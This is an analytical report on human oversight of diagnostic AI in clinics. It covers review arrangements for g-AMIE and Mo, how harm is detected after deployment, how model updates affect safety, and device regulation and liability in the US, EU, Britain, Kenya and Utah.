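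After reviewers edited g-AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses, graders rated the list as better in only four of the 60 scenarios and as worse in 13. Editing improved the list in 12 of the doctors' cases. This pattern is expected, because a reviewer has more to correct when the first answer is worse. Chance could also explain some of it, since unusually good lists are more likely to get worse and unusually poor ones to get better.

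Reviewers' edits also helped in ways the diagnosis score doesn't measure. Reviewers removed invented facts, often added advice to seek more urgent care, and improved follow-up plans. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked gallbladder inflammation too low. A reviewer could find such a mistake by comparing the note with the transcript. But reviewers couldn't ask the patient a quick question, and some complained about this in interviews. If g-AMIE had never asked about an important symptom, the reviewer could only guess or request a new consultation.

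Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. If a full consultation lasts 20 minutes, a doctor could review five cases an hour instead of seeing three patients. This estimated saving comes from comparing two separate studies. Reviewers also found the work tiring, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes.

#### Rating replies after they are sent

Mo sent its replies to patients immediately, and a GP then had to rate each one within 15 minutes. GPs could hide a bad reply, but then had to take over the conversation. After every chat, they also reviewed the whole exchange and wrote to the patient.

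Lizée and colleagues report that GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three more. The GPs found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of the 298 completed conversations but judged none dangerous overall. By the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous conversations could be as high as 1%. The GPs worked for the service Alan was evaluating, and the study had no reference standard, so any error they missed would have counted as good advice.

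Many conversations could also have finished within the fifteen minutes before the first rating was due, because Mo typically replied within seconds, patients replied in about a minute, and Mo sent about four messages per conversation. If Mo had told the bus driver to take an antacid and rest, the driver might have closed the app before a GP hid the message.

| | Watching live | Sign-off first | Rating soon after |
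|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | 100 patients in Boston | Actors in 60 scenarios | 298 completed patient chats in France |
| Delay for the patient | Chat has to fit the doctor's schedule | No diagnosis until a doctor approves it | None, but corrections can take 15 minutes |
| Doctor's time | The whole chat and a talk afterwards | About 60% of a text consultation | Every message, a final review and a check-in |
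| Errors it can best catch | Missing questions and immediate danger | Wrong diagnoses and plans, before the patient sees them | Wrong advice, if the patient hasn't acted on it |

No trial has compared the three arrangements directly. Sign-off seems best suited to a diagnosis that can wait a few hours. It would also have given a doctor the chance to remove cancer from AMIE's list before the Boston patient read it and became anxious. A possible heart attack can't wait that long, so a clinic that uses sign-off still needs an emergency rule that works without a doctor.

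### Changing the order of work

Asking doctors to record their own view first is the best tested of the safeguards that change how doctors and AI work together. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it didn't clearly change the overall score, but it did show the effect of the AI's advice. After doctors read the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A clinic can't count these changes unless it records the doctor's first view.

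Seeing a doctor's mistaken view can make an AI's diagnosis less accurate. Lopez and colleagues found that notes from an expert doctor made models 20 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis, partly because they could copy it. Notes from a doctor who had missed the diagnosis made them 5 points less likely to list it on average, and GPT-4o 30 points less likely. Telling the model that the doctor was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three newer models tested, and kept the benefit of good notes. This change to the prompt is easy to make, but the evidence so far comes from simulated doctors.

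A second safeguard is to have the AI argue against the leading diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO and the system tested by Everett and colleagues both included this step and did well, but neither result shows how much the step contributed. Barish and colleagues recommend a simpler version, in which the doctor asks an AI that agrees with everything to "play devil's advocate".

The display could also show which information is missing. In the Boston study, AMIE kept a list of missing information, but the study didn't test whether showing clinicians the list would help them. The closest tested example is the alert for missing vital signs in the Kenyan traffic-light tool, but that alert was one of the tool's many checks.

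Much of the other advice to clinics is sensible but untested. In their 5R framework, Barish and colleagues tell hospital doctors not to use an LLM during a cardiac arrest or for drug doses, and to pause for 60 seconds after each use to ask themselves why they missed anything the LLM found. They support the framework with research on reflection and one example, in which an LLM suggested that a cancer drug had damaged a patient's lungs. Nobody has compared doctors who follow the framework with doctors who don't.

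Included Health (2026) has more evidence for its approach, which combines its risk classifier with support from senior executives, testing before launch and continuing review by clinicians. The company piloted all of these together, so the results suggest that the whole package can work but don't show which parts a smaller clinic could safely leave out.

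## How would harm be detected after deployment, and who answers for it?

A clinic that deploys a diagnostic AI will probably miss most of the harm the AI causes unless staff look for it. In the United States, the duty to report such harm applies only to medical devices, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI. The law on who pays for a wrong diagnosis is also unsettled.

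### Why a missed diagnosis leaves so little trace

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells the bus driver in March that he has reflux. In July he has a heart attack and is treated at a hospital in another city. The doctors there have no reason to ask what a chatbot told him four months earlier. The clinic's records show a reflux diagnosis and no return visit, just as they would if he had recovered.

Even if the clinic hears about the heart attack, it may be unable to reconstruct what happened. A medical record usually contains the clinician's final note, but not the list of diagnoses on the screen at the time or the version of the model that produced it. At Penda, officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so a reader can't always tell whether a diagnosis came from the officer or the AI. With a general chatbot, the conversation stays in the patient's account.

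A single missed heart attack proves little about an AI, because doctors miss them too. To find out whether the AI leads to more missed heart attacks, somebody has to compare the rates with and without it.

### How many patients would it take?

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of a harm that has not yet been observed. Detecting an increase in a harm that already happens takes far more patients. The table assumes that an AI raises the rate of a serious harm by half. It uses the formula from the earlier estimate for a misdiagnosis trial, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The last column shows how long Penda's clinics, with 400,000 visits a year, would need to see enough patients for both groups.

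| Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Patients in each group | Time at Penda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 in 100 | 7,700 | Two weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 78,000 | Five months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 784,000 | Four years |

Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare clinical events would take more than 100,000 patients. Their data give a similar estimate. In the group without AI, 17 of 4,654 patients (0.37%) died or went to hospital. A trial would need about 60,000 patients in each group to detect a reduction of one quarter in that rate, and more after accounting for similarities between patients seen by the same officer.

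All these figures are correct only if the researchers find every harm. In one of the emergency department studies that Newman-Toker cites, following up with patients revealed 18 times as many harmful events as reading their charts did. Better follow-up will often be cheaper than adding patients. A clinic that relied on charts and found only one harm in 18 would need 18 times as many patients, or 1.4 million in each group for the middle row.

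The clinic also needs a comparison group, which it loses once it gives the AI to everyone. It can then only compare this year with last year, when the flu season and the staff were different. Penda avoided this in its first study by turning the tool on for a random half of its officers, and any chain of clinics could do the same during a rollout.

### Ways of looking

#### Running the system silently

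A clinic can run a model in the background before anyone sees its advice, as Penda did for officers without the tool. Doctors can then compare the model's warnings with what the clinicians did and what later happened to the patients. This method finds bad advice before it can mislead anybody. It can't show how clinicians will respond to the advice or whether the software will display it properly. It also doesn't suit an AI that interviews patients, because the AI can't ask them questions while running in the background.

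Running a model silently also raises an awkward question about duty. Before one of the deaths in Penda's first study, the hidden model had raised red alerts. Someone monitoring them might have been able to step in, but would have had thousands of other alerts to deal with.

#### Auditing transcripts

Reading a random sample of conversations gives a fair estimate of how often errors occur, but small samples miss rare errors. If a chatbot makes a dangerous error in one conversation in 200, a doctor who reads 100 transcripts a month has a 39% chance of seeing one each month. The doctor would have to read about 600 transcripts to raise the chance to 95%, and would still have to recognise the error.

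A clinic can find more errors by reading the transcripts of patients who came back within two weeks or whose diagnosis changed than by reading the same number of transcripts at random. Those transcripts can't give an overall error rate, because the clinic chose them for signs of trouble, so a careful clinic would also read a random sample.

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, lists review of sampled conversations by independent clinicians as one option for monitoring devices after deployment. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the other options are repeating the tests that a device passed before sale and watching for gradual changes in its performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising. These systems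 could read every transcript, but they may make the same mistakes as the model they supervise.

#### Following patients up

Follow-up can be nearly complete when someone is assigned to do it. In the Kenyan trial, research assistants called again daily when nobody answered, and only 90 of about 9,700 patients were lost to follow-up. Penda's calls in its earlier study had reached fewer than 40% of patients. To find a missed cancer, though, a clinic would have to check hospital and death records a year or more later, which is practical only where a national system or an insurer holds them in one place.

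#### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting takes few resources, but it depends on somebody suspecting the AI. The Kenyan trial was stricter, requiring staff to report every death and hospitalization within 48 hours, whatever the apparent cause, to the sponsor, the ethics committees and an independent safety board. The board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Ordinary clinics seldom have similar oversight.

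A report is much more useful if it includes the exact advice, the model version, the model's instructions and whether the clinician opened the advice. The trial itself needed this kind of record, because an error in the software settings briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the AI, leading to 45 protocol breaches. The team quickly found and fixed the error, but a clinic that doesn't log who can see the advice might never notice a similar one.

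### When the model changes

A system can pass all these checks and then change. Agweyu and colleagues tested one release of GPT-4o and describe their results as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". They expect newer models to do better, which is probably true on average, but a newer model can still make errors that the older one did not.

Suppose the old and new versions of a model each diagnose 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly. The update may have fixed 40 errors and introduced 40 others. Doctors who had learned where the old version went wrong would keep checking for the fixed errors and could miss the new ones. If the new errors include missed heart attacks and the fixed ones were mostly misdiagnosed rashes, the update has made the system more dangerous without changing its score. Retesting therefore has to compare the versions case by case.

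Instructions written for one model may not work the same way with another either. With Penda's prompt, another model might raise twice as many red alerts as GPT-4o, or half as many, so the clinics would have to set the threshold again.

Keeping the old model only partly solves the problem, because it preserves known flaws and the developer may withdraw the model. Waiting for certainty isn't possible either. OpenAI's leading model changed between September and November 2026, and at that pace several generations of the model would be replaced during a four-year study of a rare harm. Findings about people, such as how often busy officers act on a red alert, probably stay valid longer than accuracy figures.

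American device law is poorly suited to software that keeps changing. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to file a *predetermined change control plan* describing the changes they intend to make and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new application.

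Such a plan works best for a company that controls its own model, but many companies build on someone else's. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), reports that the FDA would still hold the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. The agency asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in a model they don't own, perhaps through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the FDA information about their models, which device manufacturers could cite in their applications.

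### Which tools count as medical devices in the United States

Clinical decision support escapes American device rules if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. And that professional must be able to review the basis for them independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. Applied to the bus driver, the guidance leads to roughly these results:

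| Use | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| His doctor types in symptoms and test results and gets a differential diagnosis | Exempt, or left alone by the FDA | The guidance gives almost exactly this example |
| The software also reads his heart tracing | Device | It analyses a signal |
| The software warns his doctor that he may be having a heart attack | Device | The decision is urgent |
| An AI made for the purpose interviews him and suggests diagnoses to him | Device | The advice goes to a patient |
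| He asks a general chatbot | Outside FDA oversight in practice | Its maker doesn't sell it as a diagnostic tool |

The version of AMIE that analysed skin photographs would be a device even if only doctors used it, because the FDA treats any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image.

The last two rows of the table are the hardest to defend. The same model could power both, and the driver could ask both the same question. Yet a company that builds a careful medical interviewer takes on duties that the maker of a general chatbot avoids, even though tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every day. MedTech Dive quotes Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026) suggests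 that ChatGPT Health may test how long general AI companies can avoid FDA oversight.

The fourth condition, independent review, has a different weakness. The FDA recommends that software show its sources, describe how its developers validated it and point out missing information. An LLM can cite a guideline, but the citation may not explain why the model chose one diagnosis over another. The trial by Chanda and colleagues suggested that citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Because of the risk of automation bias, the FDA's guidance denies the exemption to software used for urgent decisions, when doctors have no time to check the output. Doctors with five minutes per patient may not have much more time to check it.

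None of this amounts to a policy for generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. Many companies stay with administrative tools that need no approval, and one lawyer told the publication that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". A few are moving ahead, and in March 2026 the agency gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up review. A pilot called TEMPO lets some companies offer digital health products without prior authorisation while they collect data on patient outcomes.

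The August discussion paper would rank software by how directly it influences a decision and how much harm a wrong output could do. It had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part ranking but warns that poorly judged rules could delay useful tools. The discussion paper isn't even draft guidance, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

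The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would bring good tools to patients sooner, and monitoring could quickly reveal a common error. But the idea deserves more suspicion than it may get, because monitoring would take years to reveal a one-in-10,000 harm, even with perfect records. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has asked the agency to report whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after deployment.

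### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no exemption like the American one for software that advises doctors. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it to inform the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients, whoever uses it. Such software is in class IIa at least, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess it before sale, but the ALLIANCE trial showed that certification doesn't guarantee better diagnosis. The regulation usually doesn't cover general chatbots because their makers don't claim a medical purpose for them.

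The AI Act adds a second set of rules. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU amended the Act in summer 2026 to postpone duties such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). These include systems that triage emergency patients. The deadline is August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which in the Act's original text include medical devices.

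The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, as the amendments did not postpone it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and the amendments mostly cosmetic, since they delayed the requirements for high-risk systems without changing them.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software under rules from 2002, whose application also depends on the maker's stated purpose. These rules predate LLMs and put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant. Stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents took effect in June 2025. As in the EU, these duties don't apply to a chatbot that nobody sells as a medical product.

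### Kenya and Utah

Kenya's device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult lay outside its scope, so Agweyu and colleagues did not need a permit to test it as a device. In the United States, parts of the tool might well count as a device, since some of its red alerts warn of life-threatening illness. An ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission did approve the Kenyan trial, and the safety board monitored it. Those safeguards came with the research, so a clinic that simply installs such a tool in Kenya would have little outside oversight of the software itself.

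Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI act without a clinician, though for prescription renewals rather than diagnosis. The state can suspend some of its own rules, but not federal device law, for companies that test AI under an agreement. In January 2026 it announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI would work alone. If they found no harmful errors in those 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Renewing a blood pressure tablet is much easier to get right than explaining a new chest pain, so a good result in Utah would be weak evidence that autonomous diagnosis is safe.

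### Who pays for a wrong diagnosis?

Under ordinary negligence law in the United States and Britain, a patient has to show that a clinician gave worse care than a competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by installing a new model version without testing it. Claims against the developer are harder to win. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and a developer can argue that a trained professional stood between its software and the patient. The developer's contract with the hospital may also change who pays.

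The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will strengthen patients' claims for harm caused by products sold from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively hard to prove.

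No widely reported judgment has yet settled who is liable when an LLM contributes to a missed diagnosis. The lawsuits against OpenAI over users in distress may show whether courts will treat a chatbot's answers as a product, but they involve no doctor who could share liability.

### Should the doctor take the blame?

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that American doctors' organisations lobbied the FDA in October to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these tools, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

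Experiments support much of that argument. Doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still became less accurate when its advice was wrong, and a doctor can't discover that a model fails in one case in 200 by examining one patient, however carefully. The exemption for decision support makes the doctor's position worse. The software is exempt from regulation because a doctor can supposedly check its advice, so the doctor is the obvious person to sue when the check fails.

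The reply is that some errors can be seen only in the consulting room. If the bus driver mentions the stairs and his doctor leaves them out of the prompt, no developer could have prevented the mistake. A doctor who isn't held responsible also has less reason to ask an extra question. Hospitals decide which tool to buy, how many cases a doctor has to review in an hour and whether anyone retests the model after an update.

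Both sides have a point, and it would be sensible to hold each party responsible for the errors it could realistically have prevented. Developers can test for failures that recur across thousands of patients, while doctors can notice that a patient is grey and sweating. The division is less clear in practice. Owens told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

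Blaming doctors for following bad advice could also make them reject more good advice, which was already the more harmful mistake in two of the trials. Fear of lawsuits may have this effect unless ignoring the AI looks just as risky. It might soon look that way, because lawyers could use logs of ignored alerts as evidence. The Kenyan panel judged most of the officers' responses to red alerts unjustified. Hospitals may be tempted to keep no log, which would leave injured patients unable to prove what the AI told the doctor.
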